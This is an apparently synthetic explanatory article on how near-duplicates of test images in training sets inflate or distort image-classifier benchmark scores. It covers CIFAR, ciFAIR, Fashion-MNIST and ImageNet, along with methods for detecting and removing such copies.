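# Near-duplicate images shared by training and test sets: detection, removal and effect on benchmark scores

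## What near-duplicates are and how they distort a test score

Near-duplicate images are versions of one photograph that differ only in processing, such as colour, contrast, resolution, cropping or a watermark. They matter in computer vision because researchers judge a model by its answers on images that were not in its training data, but the training data often contains near-duplicates of those images.

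An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "dog" or "lorry", to a picture. Developers train it on a collection of labelled pictures, called the training set, by adjusting the numbers inside a neural network until its answers match the labels. They then run the trained model on a second labelled collection, the test set, and report its accuracy, which is the percentage of correct answers. A benchmark is a published test set, usually with a matching training set, on which many groups compare their models.

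A test score estimates the model's accuracy on all the pictures it might ever have to label, which nobody can measure directly. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) explain that this estimate is reliable when the test set is large enough and the model does not depend on it. A copy of a test picture in the training set makes the model depend on the test set. If the picture shows a dog, the model may label it correctly because it has learned what dogs look like (generalisation) or because it stored the label of that photograph during training (memorisation), and the score counts both as correct.

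Neural networks have ample room to memorise. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, note that standard training typically reaches 95 to 100% accuracy on the training set itself, usually including mislabelled pictures, and that networks can fit even large training sets with random labels. They define the memorisation of a training example as a difference between two probabilities:

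memorisation = P(correct on the example, trained with it) − P(correct on the example, trained without it)

If a network labels a photograph correctly in 95 of 100 training runs that include it and in 20 of 100 that leave it out, the value is 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. The influence of one training picture on one test answer is the share of runs with the training picture in which the network labels the test picture correctly, minus the same share for runs without it.

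Feldman and Zhang estimated both quantities on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of 60,000 thumbnail-sized pictures in 100 classes, by training thousands of networks on random 70% portions of the training set. They found 1,015 pairs, covering 888 test pictures, in which a memorised training picture strongly influenced a test picture of the same class. When they trained new networks without the influential training pictures, accuracy fell from 72.1% to 45.4% on those 888 test pictures and from 76.1% to 73.5% on the whole test set. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from one series. But more than 80% of the pairs fell below 0.4, and most of those were only lookalikes. The researchers had also picked the pairs for their large influence. The 27-point drop therefore doesn't measure the effect of near-duplicates on CIFAR-100 scores, but it does show how much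 the answer on one test picture can depend on one training picture.

### Exact duplicates, near-duplicates and very similar images

In *Do we train on test data?*, Barz and Denzler (2019) sorted pairs of matching images into categories that suit most of the later literature. In an exact duplicate, almost all pixels of the two images are identical or nearly identical, as when a holiday photograph of a dog is saved twice under different file names. A near-duplicate comes from the same camera shot but was processed differently, as when the owner crops and brightens the dog photograph before posting it. A very similar image is a different shot of the same or an almost identical scene, such as another photograph taken a moment later, after the dog's tail has moved.

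Where to stop counting is a matter of dispute. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, required the same object in the same pose. They accepted changes of zoom, colour and stretch, as well as small shifts, and rejected pairs in which the object had rotated. The instructions for annotators in *Datamodels* (2022) ask for pictures of the exact same object and do accept rotated or flipped versions. Search procedures differ too, and so do the totals: for CIFAR-10, the ten-class sibling of CIFAR-100, Recht and colleagues counted about 8% of the test set and Barz and Denzler just over 3%. A leakage rate means little without the definition behind it. (Leakage is the presence in the training data of test images or near-duplicates of them.)

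Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, describe any instance of leakage by three distinctions:

- Either the images alone are in the training data, or the images together with their labels or captions.
- The overlap lies within one dataset, between its own training and test portions, or between two datasets, as when a training set gathered from the web contains another benchmark's test pictures.
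- The copies are identical ("hard" leakage) or nearly identical ("soft" leakage).

These distinctions can be combined. For example, a web-scale training set might contain shrunken copies of a benchmark's pictures without the benchmark's labels, which is image-only, soft leakage between datasets. Labels matter separately because a memorised label helps only if it matches the one in the test set. Hard leakage corresponds roughly to exact duplicates. Soft leakage is broader than near-duplication, since Ramos and colleagues define it by a numerical similarity score, and many of their soft pairs show the same person or object in a different pose.

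### How copies get in, and why checksums miss them

Near-duplicates accumulate as people reuse pictures. A manufacturer publishes a product photograph; a reseller downloads it and prints a shop name across it; a marketplace shrinks it and compresses it again, which discards fine detail; a blogger crops it. A program that gathers pictures from the web for a dataset may pick up all four versions. People then build new datasets out of existing ones. *E-Waste-Bench* (Lobandi, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) audited nine public collections of electronic-waste photographs, 87,830 images in all, and found that 42% were exact or altered copies of other images in the same collection. In the largest collection, 25,480 of the 29,120 images were copies.

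Splitting such a collection at random almost guarantees leakage. If 80% of the images go to training, a test image with one copy in the collection has an 80% chance that the copy is in the training set. With three copies, the chance that at least one is there is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. In the collection that Lobandi and colleagues assembled themselves, a random split would leave 75% of test images with a near-duplicate in training.

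Small edits do little to make a copy harmless. Developers routinely shift, crop and recolour training pictures at random so that the network becomes insensitive to such changes. Barz and Denzler point out that these random changes may, in effect, add a lightly edited copy to the training set.

Comparing checksums takes the least computation of any check for copies. A checksum, or cryptographic hash, is a short string that an algorithm such as MD5 or SHA-256 computes from the bytes of a file. Identical files give the same string, but changing a single byte gives an entirely different one. Checksums therefore suit only exact matches, as Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022) explains, and they miss even an exact duplicate of an image if someone has saved it in another file format. In *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) compared both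 checksums and pixels in a widely used collection of brain-tumour scans. MD5 found none of the 1,600 test images in the training set, while the pixel comparison found 460, or 28.75%. Some security benchmarks turn computer programs into pictures, and *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) shows two Android apps with different SHA-256 hashes whose pictures are identical pixel for pixel, one on each side of the published split.

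### The arithmetic of a leaked test set

Call the test images with a detected copy in the training data the leaked subset, and the rest the clean subset. If the leaked subset makes up a share *p* of the test set, the reported accuracy is a weighted average:

reported = (1 − *p*) × clean + *p* × leaked

Subtracting the clean accuracy from both sides leaves

reported − clean = *p* × (leaked − clean)

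Suppose a test set has 10,000 images, and 500 of them (5%) are leaked, meaning they have near-duplicates in the training set. If a model labels 99% of the leaked images and 80% of the other 9,500 correctly, it gets 495 + 7,600 = 8,095 right, for a reported accuracy of 80.95%. This is 0.95 points above its accuracy on the clean images, which is 5% of the 19-point gap between its accuracy on leaked and clean images.

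The formula can also be solved for clean accuracy, given a reported score. Recht and colleagues collected new test images for CIFAR-10, and common models scored eight to nine points lower on them than on the original test set. To check whether near-duplicates in the original set could explain the drop, they took a model with a reported accuracy of 93% and assumed that it labelled all the near-duplicates (8% of the test set) correctly. Its clean accuracy would then be (0.93 − 0.08) / 0.92, or about 92.4%. Near-duplicates could account for 0.6 points of the drop, so most of it had some other cause.

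Leakage can add only a few points to an accurate model's score, because the clean score is already close to 100%. The effect is larger as a share of the errors. If a fraction *p* of the test images is leaked and the model gets all of them right, its reported error rate is (1 − *p*) times its clean error rate, so 8% leakage hides 8% of the errors. That can matter on a mature benchmark, since Barz and Denzler observe that competing models sometimes differ by only one or two points, and models with more capacity are better able to memorise.

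### Why the difference is only an estimate

The reported score minus the clean score measures inflation due to leakage only if the leaked images would have been exactly as hard as the clean ones without their copies in the training set. There is no reason to expect this. Frequently copied pictures may be well-lit, well-framed shots that any model would label correctly, or they may come disproportionately from a difficult class.

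The quantity to compare with is the model's accuracy on the leaked subset after training *without* the copies. Call it the unaided accuracy. The difference then splits into two terms:

reported − clean = *p* × (leaked − unaided) + *p* × (unaided − clean)

Only the term with "leaked − unaided" is inflation. The other term measures how easy the leaked images are. In the invented example, if the unaided accuracy is 90%, inflation is 5% of 9 points, or 0.45 points, which is less than half of the apparent 0.95. If it is 60%, inflation is 1.95 points, and the simple subtraction understates it by about half.

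Lobandi and colleagues ran an experiment that separates the two terms. They trained a standard network on a training set with every detected near-duplicate of a test image removed, then put the near-duplicates back and trained again. They scored both versions on the same test images against labels from human annotators.

| Test images | Accuracy, copies left out | Accuracy, copies in training |
|---|---|---|
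| 3,588 with a near-duplicate | 67.3% | 67.6% |
| 6,173 without one | 62.6% | 62.4% |

The copies added 0.3 points on the affected images, well within the noise, and less than 0.1 points on the whole test set. Nearly all of the 5.2-point gap in the right-hand column existed before any copy entered the training set. Someone with only that column would overestimate the inflation at 1.9 points by multiplying the whole gap by the 37% share of leaked images.

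A model had labelled the training images, and when Lobandi and colleagues scored the same networks against that model's labels instead of human ones, putting the copies back raised accuracy by 3.0 points. Their explanation is that a network that has memorised a copy reproduces its group's label, right or wrong, and a wrong label counts as correct if the test labels contain the same mistake. The model's labels matched the human ones on only 66% of the test images, so memorising them often gave the wrong answer under human labels. The near-zero result may therefore not apply to datasets with accurate training labels, where memorisation should help more.

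The brain-scan study is harder to interpret. Vangala and colleagues scored nine network designs on the full test set and again without the 460 leaked images. Removing these images raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class, on a scale from 0 to 1) by 0.009 on average, and the weakest network rose from 0.589 to 0.622. They conclude that memorisation does not drive performance on the leaked images, but grant that those images may be harder than the rest. To test for difficulty, they used two models that had not trained on these collections and so could not have memorised them. One did better on the leaked images, by 0.035, and the other did worse, by 0.101, which they report as a failed control. They also compared which regions of the scans influenced the networks' answers and found little difference between leaked and clean images, which is some evidence for their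 view. The stable score is weaker evidence than they suggest, because memorisation could have raised accuracy on the leaked images by about as much as their difficulty lowered it. Retraining without the copies would have settled the question, but they trained the nine networks only on the official training set, which includes the copies.

Ramos and colleagues add a different safeguard, a random subset of the test set with as many images as the leaked subset. It guards against chance variation in a small sample, but it cannot correct for leaked images that are unusually easy or hard, because random images are of average difficulty.

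### Finding the copies

Most searches for near-duplicates convert each image to a compact form, find the training images closest to each test image, keep only the pairs that meet a similarity cut-off, and pass those to a person to check.

The way a search represents images determines which kinds of edited copies it can find. Vangala and colleagues shrank each scan to 64 × 64 grey pixels and adjusted the values to remove differences in overall brightness and contrast. Other studies use a perceptual hash, a short string of bits that stays mostly the same after small edits. The most common choice for large collections is an embedding, which is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a neural network computes from an image. Similar images get similar lists.

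To compare two embeddings **a** and **b**, researchers usually take their cosine similarity:

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the denominator is the product of the two lists' lengths as vectors. The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. For (3, 4) and (6, 8) it is 50 / (5 × 10) = 1, and for (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24 / 25 = 0.96. A nearest-neighbour search finds the training images with the highest similarity to each test image. A computer can compare every pair in small datasets, but for hundreds of millions of images, researchers build an index that narrows the search and may miss some matches.

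The threshold is the similarity above which the detector flags a pair as duplicates. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that are real duplicates, and recall is the share of real duplicates that the detector flags. If a dataset has 150 duplicate pairs and the detector flags 100 pairs, 90 of them correctly, precision is 90% and recall is 60%. A higher threshold generally raises precision and lowers recall.

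Ramos and colleagues used strict similarity thresholds, which kept false matches rare but missed most altered copies. They rotated, cropped, blurred, recoloured or otherwise altered 5,000 photographs, then searched for the originals among 31,783 images using embeddings from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions. At 0.95, their threshold for soft leakage, the detector found every unaltered copy but only 16% of the altered ones. At 0.98, their threshold for hard leakage, it found 8% of the altered ones. Some alterations, such as inverted colours, were drastic, but leakage rates from this method are still clearly minimums. At most about two in ten million unrelated pairs passed the 0.95 threshold. Comparing 5,000 test images with a million training images makes five billion pairs, so that rate would still produce about a thousand false matches.

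Candidate pairs are inspected by eye because a detector can flag images that are not duplicates. In the overlap check for *OmniVCBench* (2026), a benchmark that includes microscopy images and charts, which share generic layouts, perceptual hashing flagged 22,768 candidate pairs, but manual review confirmed no duplicates. Barz and Denzler also inspected their pairs by hand, expecting a threshold alone to yield many false positives. Vangala and colleagues added two simple tests of the detector itself. They raised the threshold from 0.98 to 0.995, and the count fell only from 460 to 432, as expected of true copies. They also ran the detector on a collection of chest X-rays with no known duplicates, and it flagged nothing.

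Some remedies require identifying whole groups of copies, but linking matched pairs to form these groups can cause errors. If image A matches B and B matches C, a simple procedure puts all three in one group even when A and C look nothing alike. An early attempt by Lobandi and colleagues merged 76,558 product shots on white backgrounds this way. They then required every image to match the central image of its group.

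### Remedies

Researchers who find leakage can respond in several ways:

- They can delete the copies from the training set, the option Ramos and colleagues prefer, which keeps the test set intact but means training the model again.
- They can delete the leaked images from the test set, which works for finished models but leaves a smaller test set, and perhaps an easier or harder one.
- They can replace the leaked test images with new ones from the same source, as Barz and Denzler did for CIFAR.
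- When building a new dataset, they can split it by group, so that all versions of a photograph land on the same side.
- If they can change neither set, they can report the score on the full test set next to the score on the clean subset.

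## CIFAR: finding variants with a trained network and replacing test images

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are benchmarks that each contain 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-10 has ten broad classes, such as "frog" and "truck", with 6,000 pictures each. CIFAR-100 has a hundred narrower classes, such as "cockroach" and "lawn mower", with 600 pictures each. Networks train quickly on such small pictures, which helped make both benchmarks popular. Recht and colleagues note that CIFAR-10 was the second most common dataset in papers at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2017.

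### How variants survived the makers' filters

Both benchmarks come from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million web pictures. *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images* (Krizhevsky, 2009) describes how researchers at MIT and New York University built the collection by entering every non-abstract noun in WordNet, a lexical database of English, into several search engines. They kept roughly the first 3,000 results for each noun and shrank them to 32 × 32 pixels. They removed perfect duplicates only among the results for the same noun, so a photograph that came up under two nouns could stay in the collection twice.

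This must have happened often, because many of the search terms are synonyms. Recht and colleagues traced the pictures in CIFAR-10 back to their search terms. The "frog" class includes pictures found with "american toad" and "bufo americanus", which are names for one species, and with "bullfrog" and "rana catesbeiana", which are names for another. *Out-distribution aware Self-training in an Open World Setting* (2020) had to remove 24,000 copies of CIFAR-10 test images and 60,000 copies of CIFAR-100 test images from Tiny Images to train on it without leaking the CIFAR test sets. These figures presumably include the originals of the 10,000 test images in each benchmark, which would leave about 14,000 further copies for CIFAR-10 and 50,000 for CIFAR-100.

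To make CIFAR-10, Krizhevsky's team paid students to go through the search results for each class and reject pictures that did not show it. The instruction sheet told the students not to worry much about duplicates, because the team would remove the rest later. The team did so by L2 distance. A 32 × 32 colour picture consists of 3,072 numbers, namely a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. The L2 distance between pictures **x** and **y** is the square root of the summed squared differences between matching numbers:

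d(**x**, **y**) = √((x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (x₃₀₇₂ − y₃₀₇₂)²)

Krizhevsky writes that the threshold was loose enough to catch "re-saved JPEGs and the like". Re-saving a picture changes each value only a little, so the distance stays small. Other harmless edits produce a large distance. If someone brightens a picture by 20 levels on a scale from 0 to 255, the distance is 20 × √3072, or about 1,109. Changing ten pixels by 200 levels in all three colours, which could add or remove a small object, gives almost the same distance, about 1,095. Shifting a picture by one or two pixels changes the values along every edge. A threshold loose enough to catch all such variants would also catch unrelated pictures with similar backgrounds, such as two aeroplanes against a blue sky.

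After this step the team split the images at random into training and test sets, so the remaining variants ended up in both. Splitting them again does not reveal the problem. Recht and colleagues pooled CIFAR-10's training and test images, made five new splits and retrained three networks on each. Accuracy stayed within a percentage point of the original scores, as expected if every random split leaves about as many variants shared between the two sets as the first did.

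### Searching with a network trained on the same pictures

Barz and Denzler needed a similarity measure that small edits would barely affect, so they compared embeddings instead of pixels. For each benchmark, they trained a small network with a wide, shallow design on the 50,000 training images. In *Deep Learning is not a Matter of Depth but of Good Training*, they had found that this design was competitive on CIFAR-100 with a network ten times deeper and trained four times faster than that network.

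The embedding comes from the global average pooling layer, near the end of the network. The layers before it produce small grids, each recording how strongly one visual pattern is present at each position in the image. The pooling layer averages each grid, which leaves one number per pattern and discards most of the information about where the pattern was.

Such an embedding changes little under small edits because of data augmentation, which randomly alters training images but keeps their labels. A frog shifted two pixels to the left must still be classified as "frog". The same applies to a slightly greener frog if the random changes include colour. Training penalises weights that give a different answer after these changes, so it favours patterns that survive them. The pooling layer also helps with shifts, because the average stays almost the same when a pattern moves within the layer's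 grid.

Barz and Denzler then divided each embedding by its own length, so that all of them had length 1. For two such embeddings **a** and **b**,

|**a** − **b**|² = |**a**|² + |**b**|² − 2 **a** · **b** = 2 − 2 cos(**a**, **b**)

Ranking pairs by distance therefore gives the same order as ranking them by cosine similarity. A distance of 0.2 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.98.

For each test image, they found the nearest training image, then sorted the pairs by distance, smallest first. One annotator went down the list in an interface that showed both images, their distance and a map of the pixel differences. The annotator marked each pair as an exact duplicate, a near-duplicate, very similar or different, and stopped after marking 20 pairs in a row as different. They also searched for copies within the test set.

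The method finds recoloured and shifted copies that L2 distance misses, and it spares the annotator from checking most of the 10,000 pairs, but it can still miss copies. The network was trained to tell classes apart, which doesn't require preserving differences between two oranges. The nearest neighbour of a test image may therefore be a different orange, with the true copy second, and the annotator would never see the copy. The search also stops after 20 consecutive pairs without a duplicate, which could easily leave many duplicates further down the list. In a stretch where one pair in ten is still a duplicate, the chance that 20 consecutive pairs contain none is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. Where one in twenty is a duplicate, the chance is 36%.

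### The copies and the scores on them

Barz and Denzler found the following numbers of duplicates, counting very similar images as well as exact duplicates and near-duplicates:

| Test images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| With a copy in the training set | 286 | 891 |
| With a copy only within the test set | 39 | 104 |
| Total | 325 (3.25%) | 995 (9.95%) |

"Do We Train on Test Data?" reports in its abstract that 3.3% of CIFAR-10 test images and 10% of CIFAR-100 test images have duplicates in the training set, but these figures also include duplicates within the test set. The shares with duplicates in the training set are 2.86% and 8.91%. A duplicate within the test set makes one photograph count twice in the score, which is a smaller problem because the model has not trained on it.

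Most of the pairs are near-duplicates. CIFAR-10 has no exact duplicates, but CIFAR-100 has some, and Barz and Denzler suspect that its makers skipped the removal step. Krizhevsky calls the procedure for CIFAR-100 "identical" to the one for CIFAR-10, but the surviving exact duplicates are good evidence against this, because an L2 filter that catches re-saved files should also catch identical ones. The procedures differed in at least one other way. According to an appendix to Krizhevsky's report, students could accept pictures with several objects for CIFAR-100 classes with plural names.

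Narrow classes seem to make the problem worse. Barz and Denzler suppose that it is easier to find 5,000 different pictures of birds than 500 different pictures of maple trees. In CIFAR-100, where each class has 100 test images, they list 33 duplicates for "cockroach", 29 for "orange" and 28 for "lawn mower", but none for "bowl", "bus" or "forest". The CIFAR-10 class "airplane" has 47 among its 1,000 test images. Recht and colleagues found that its most common search term was "stealth bomber", so the class is narrower than its name suggests. Synonymous search terms do not necessarily lead to many duplicates. The "cat" class mixes "domestic cat", "house cat" and "felis catus" but has only 11 duplicates, compared with 59 for "frog".

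Barz and Denzler tested the network ResNet-110 on the leaked images alone. It made no errors on the 286 from CIFAR-10 and mislabelled 2.9% of the 891 from CIFAR-100, or about 26. Its error rates on the full test sets were 5.3% and 26.1%. At those rates, it would have mislabelled about 15 of the leaked CIFAR-10 images and 232 of the leaked CIFAR-100 images.

Barz and Denzler take this as confirmation that the network classifies the copies from memory. The gap is too large to be chance, and memorisation probably explains most of it. But they did not retrain the network without the copies, so it is unclear how many of these images it would have labelled correctly anyway.

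### Replacing the leaked images

Barz and Denzler left the training sets unchanged and replaced the affected test images. They called the new datasets ciFAIR-10 and ciFAIR-100, for "fair CIFAR". Each test set still has 10,000 images, so a researcher can score an existing CIFAR model on ciFAIR directly.

The new images also come from Tiny Images. For each candidate, an interface showed the three nearest pictures from the existing training and test sets, and Barz and Denzler accepted the candidate only if it duplicated none of them. For CIFAR-10, they followed the instructions originally given to the students. For CIFAR-100, which has no published instruction sheet, they inferred the rules from the existing pictures. Those pictures include some line drawings and cartoons, which the CIFAR-10 rules exclude, so Barz and Denzler accepted a few as well.

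They then compared six networks on the old and new test sets. They found no trained CIFAR models to download for any of the six designs, so they trained all of them, with the original code where it was available. The table gives the error rates:

| Network | CIFAR-10 | ciFAIR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ciFAIR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-11 | 5.91% | 6.43% | 27.82% | 31.34% |
| ResNet-110 | 5.26% | 5.77% | 26.05% | 29.24% |
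| Wide ResNet | 3.89% | 4.25% | 18.95% | 21.48% |
| DenseNet | 3.90% | 4.20% | 18.62% | 21.02% |
| ResNeXt | 3.56% | 3.95% | 18.38% | 20.84% |
| PyramidNet | 3.58% | 4.00% | 17.05% | 19.38% |

On average, the error rate rose by 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 2.73 on CIFAR-100. The abstract describes the change as a drop in accuracy of "between 9% and 14%", but these figures are relative increases in the error rate. For instance, PyramidNet's error on CIFAR-100 rose from 17.05% to 19.38%, a relative increase of 13.7%, while its accuracy fell from 82.95% to 80.62%, a relative decrease of 2.8%. Across both benchmarks, the relative increases in error in the table range from 7.7% to 13.7%.

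The ranking of the networks stayed the same on CIFAR-100, and on CIFAR-10 only Wide ResNet and DenseNet swapped places. Their scores differed by one image on the old test set and by five on the new one, so the swap means very little. Barz and Denzler conclude that the field had not been rewarding networks merely for memorising duplicates. They caution that all six networks are large enough to memorise the whole training set. A smaller network that generalises equally well but cannot store the copies would have looked worse on CIFAR and might never have been published. The experiment can't test this because it includes no such network.

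Few researchers seem to have accepted the invitation to submit results. In February 2026 the leaderboard on the ciFAIR website still listed only the original six networks.

### The new images are harder

Error rates rise more on ciFAIR than removing the copies can explain. Removal has the largest effect on a network that labelled every removed image correctly, multiplying its error rate by 1 / (1 − share removed). Barz and Denzler removed 3.25% of the CIFAR-10 test images, so removal alone could raise the error rate by at most 3.4%. For CIFAR-100 the limit is 11.0%. All six networks exceeded both limits, with increases of 7.7% to 11.7% on CIFAR-10 and 12.3% to 13.7% on CIFAR-100, so they must have done worse on the replacements than on the images that stayed.

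On CIFAR-100, ResNet-110's error rate was an estimated 10 percentage points higher on the replacement images than on the clean originals. The network made 2,605 errors on the 10,000 original test images, about 26 of them on the 891 leaked images. That leaves about 2,579 errors on 9,109 clean images, an error rate of 28.3%. On ciFAIR-100 the rate is 29.24%, or 2,924 errors. If the network did about as well on the 104 images with copies inside the test set as on other clean images, it made about 2,550 errors on the 9,005 images that were kept and about 374 on the 995 replacements, an error rate of about 38% on the replacements. Even if it had labelled all 104 correctly, that rate would be 35%, which is too far above 28.3% to be due to chance.

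The contrast is sharper on CIFAR-10, where the same calculation gives an error rate of about 5.4% on the clean images and 16% on the 325 replacements. ResNet-110's error rose by 0.51 points on ciFAIR-10. Removing the leaked images accounts for only about 0.15 points of that increase, and the rest comes from the new images being harder.

Recht and colleagues had the same difficulty when they drew about 2,000 new CIFAR-10 test images from Tiny Images. They matched the original search terms and followed the same labelling instructions, yet ResNet-110 mislabelled 14.8% of the new images, close to the 16% for ciFAIR's replacements. One possible reason is that the makers of CIFAR had already taken many of the clear pictures. Recht and colleagues kept their test set small to reduce this risk. Their leading explanation is that people who select pictures differ slightly in what they accept, and that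 networks are sensitive to these differences.

Any difference between the old and new test images is hard to detect. Nine graduate students labeled the images that networks found hardest in both test sets, and they did no worse on the new ones. A network trained to tell old test images from new ones was right at most 53.1% of the time, barely better than guessing.

ciFAIR's selection rule may have added to the effect. Barz and Denzler rejected any candidate that closely resembled an existing picture, as they had to, but this also pushes the selection towards unusual pictures. The original clean images did not have to pass the same test. Copies that the search missed can't account for the difference between 28.3% and 29.24%, since nearly all of them would be among the images that both figures include.

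Without copies in the training set, ResNet-110 might have mislabelled 28.3% of the 891 leaked CIFAR-100 test images, the same share as of the clean images. Its error rate on the leaked images would then have been 25.4 points higher. Since these images make up 8.91% of the test set, the inflation would be about 2.3 points. If they were as hard as their replacements, it would be about 3.1 points. For CIFAR-10, the corresponding estimates are 0.15 and 0.47 points. The 3.19-point rise in error on ciFAIR-100 is thus a plausible estimate of inflation, but probably a high one.

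Deleting the leaked images avoids the search for equally hard replacements. In *Training on Test Data*, Geier (2019) did this for Fashion-MNIST, a benchmark of small clothing pictures from an online shop. Geier also ranked pairs by the features of a trained network and labelled them by hand, moving on to the next class after judging 20 pairs to be different. Two garments could differ in one feature, such as a button or a zip, and still count as very similar. Geier removed 5.98% of the test images, and the accuracy of four simple classifiers fell by 0.4 to 0.9 points.

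Deletion also changes the difficulty of a test set. A linear classifier, which has little capacity to memorise individual pictures, had the largest fall in score, from 82.9% to 82.0%. A random forest, which can memorise far more, fell only from 84.4% to 84.0%. Some of the deleted pictures were probably easy to classify even without duplicates in the training set, although differences this small could also be noise. Geier accepts that deletion makes the test set less like real clothing pictures, but argues that this matters less for a benchmark meant to compare learning methods.

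### How many copies CIFAR-10 contains

Recht and colleagues counted about 800 near-duplicates in the CIFAR-10 test set, nearly three times the 286 that Barz and Denzler found in the training set. The definitions do not explain this difference well, because Barz and Denzler's is at least as broad and also includes very similar images. But people may apply either definition loosely. For example, photographs of two different stealth bombers from the same angle can look like one aircraft at 32 × 32 pixels.

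For every test image, Recht and colleagues looked at the ten nearest training images by L2 distance and the ten nearest by structural similarity (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of small matching regions. This gave them up to 200,000 pairs to check. Barz and Denzler considered only one neighbour per test image, at most 10,000 pairs, and stopped before checking them all.

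*Watertight Data Splits*, a 2025 poster from Los Alamos National Laboratory, suggests that the search behind ciFAIR stopped too early. It shows a few duplicate pairs that remain in ciFAIR-10 and reports 192 other test images with duplicates. For ciFAIR-100, it shows some pairs and reports 32 others. The poster puts the number of known duplicates in CIFAR-10 at 482, which is 196 more than the original 286 and implies that about 2% of ciFAIR-10's test images still have copies in the training set. The total of 482, or 4.8% of the test set, lies between the two earlier counts, so missed pairs explain part of the disagreement. Looser judgements about what counts as a copy may explain the rest.

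The disagreement over how many images leaked has little effect on the scores. ResNet-110 has a reported error rate of 5.26% on CIFAR-10. If it labels all the leaked images correctly, its error on the remaining ones is 5.41% with 286 leaked images, 5.53% with 482 and 5.72% with 800. Nearly tripling the count raises the clean error rate by only 0.3 points because the network makes few errors on the clean images as well. Recht and colleagues found that most classifiers labelled 99 to 100% of their 800 near-duplicates correctly, and estimated an effect of about 0.6 points for a somewhat weaker model.

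The Los Alamos researchers wanted to find duplicates with as little human work as possible. They first tried existing measures, including SSIM, perceptual hashes and the correlation between image patches, but none was fully accurate. They then trained a Siamese network, which has two identical branches with shared weights. Each branch processes one image of a pair, and the network combines their outputs into a probability that the images match. It was trained on many pairs labelled as duplicate or not, so it learned to compare images directly, whereas Barz and Denzler found copies with a network trained only to classify them.

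Sharing weights also halves the number of parameters to train. *Learning to identify image manipulations in scientific publications* (2021), which describes a Siamese network for spotting reused figures in research papers, gives this as a reason such networks can learn from relatively few examples.

The Los Alamos researchers considered 482 known duplicates too few for training, so they made 4,000 synthetic ones. They trained one version of the network on greyscale pictures alone and another on the pictures and the values of the existing measures. Synthetic copies can only train the network to recognise edits that their makers thought of. A network could learn to recognise every synthetic copy and still miss a second photograph of the same frog taken a moment later, because the second photograph is not an edit of the first.

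The poster announced a corrected dataset, "ciFAIRer", and a comparison of networks on CIFAR, ciFAIR and the new version, as "coming soon". The laboratory does not appear to have released the dataset as of early December 2026.

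## ImageNet: duplicates that carry different labels

Exact duplicates shared by ImageNet's training and test sets lower scores, whereas copies of test images raised them on CIFAR. The ImageNet duplicates have different labels in the two sets, so a network that memorises the training label is marked wrong on the test copy.

"ImageNet" here means the version made in 2012 for a yearly competition. It has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). Each image has one of 1,000 labels. The organisers keep the test labels secret, so researchers usually treat the validation images as the test set and report accuracy on those.

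### How one photograph gets two labels

The training images come from a larger database, also called ImageNet, which Deng, Dong and colleagues filled class by class (*ImageNet*, 2009). They entered each class's synonyms from WordNet into several search engines, then repeated the searches in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw the results next to a definition of the class and judged whether each picture showed such an object.

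The workers did not choose which class suited a picture best, so they could accept a photograph of a stereo system as "loudspeaker" in one task and as "CD player" in another.

Russakovsky and colleagues chose the 1,000 classes so that none is a subcategory of another in WordNet, but a photograph can still show objects of two classes. Some classes also mean nearly the same thing, such as "laptop" and "notebook", or "sunglasses" and "sunglass" (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, 2024).

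### Which copies the makers removed

Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, used embeddings from a large network to find the ten training images nearest to each validation image, then checked whether any had a pixel L2 distance of zero from it. They found that 797 validation images (1.6%) have exact duplicates in the training set, with 831 copies in all because some have more than one. Others had reported these copies before, but Vasudevan and colleagues were the first to notice that every copy has a different label from its validation image. They inferred that ImageNet's makers had removed duplicates within each class but not across classes.

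Deng and colleagues, who built ImageNet, count the candidate images for each class "after intra-synset duplicate removal" (a synset is a WordNet entry, which corresponds to a class). They describe no comparison between classes. The validation and test images came from later searches. Russakovsky and colleagues write that they collected these images with the same strategy and split them at random, but in describing the collection they mention no check against the training set.

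They almost certainly checked for duplicates within each class. Searching again for "loudspeaker" should bring up many of the same photographs as the earlier search. Without a check, copies with matching labels should therefore be common, but Vasudevan and colleagues found none.

Kisel and colleagues recounted the duplicates and also found 797, all with conflicting labels. They concluded from duplicates within the training set that the makers had not removed duplicates by class. They found 5,836 training images in groups of two to four identical pictures. They report 5,724 groups with conflicting labels, but this must be a count of images, since 5,836 images can form at most 2,918 groups. That would leave 112 images in groups with a shared label. Such a small number among 1.28 million images suggests that the makers did remove duplicates by class but missed some copies. An appendix to the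 same article in fact repeats the inference of Vasudevan and colleagues.

The removal seems to have caught only identical files or pixels, because altered copies with matching labels survived. Vasudevan and colleagues often came across training images that were cropped, resized or otherwise processed versions of validation images, and others from the same photo session. They don't estimate how many there are. One validation image, labelled "loudspeaker", shows a set of audio equipment that also appears in eight of its ten nearest training images, under labels that include "CD player" and "cassette player". Several of those training images are exact duplicates with different labels. The ten training images nearest to a validation photograph of two dogs at play all show the same two dogs, under one of two labels.

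### Accuracy on the leaked images

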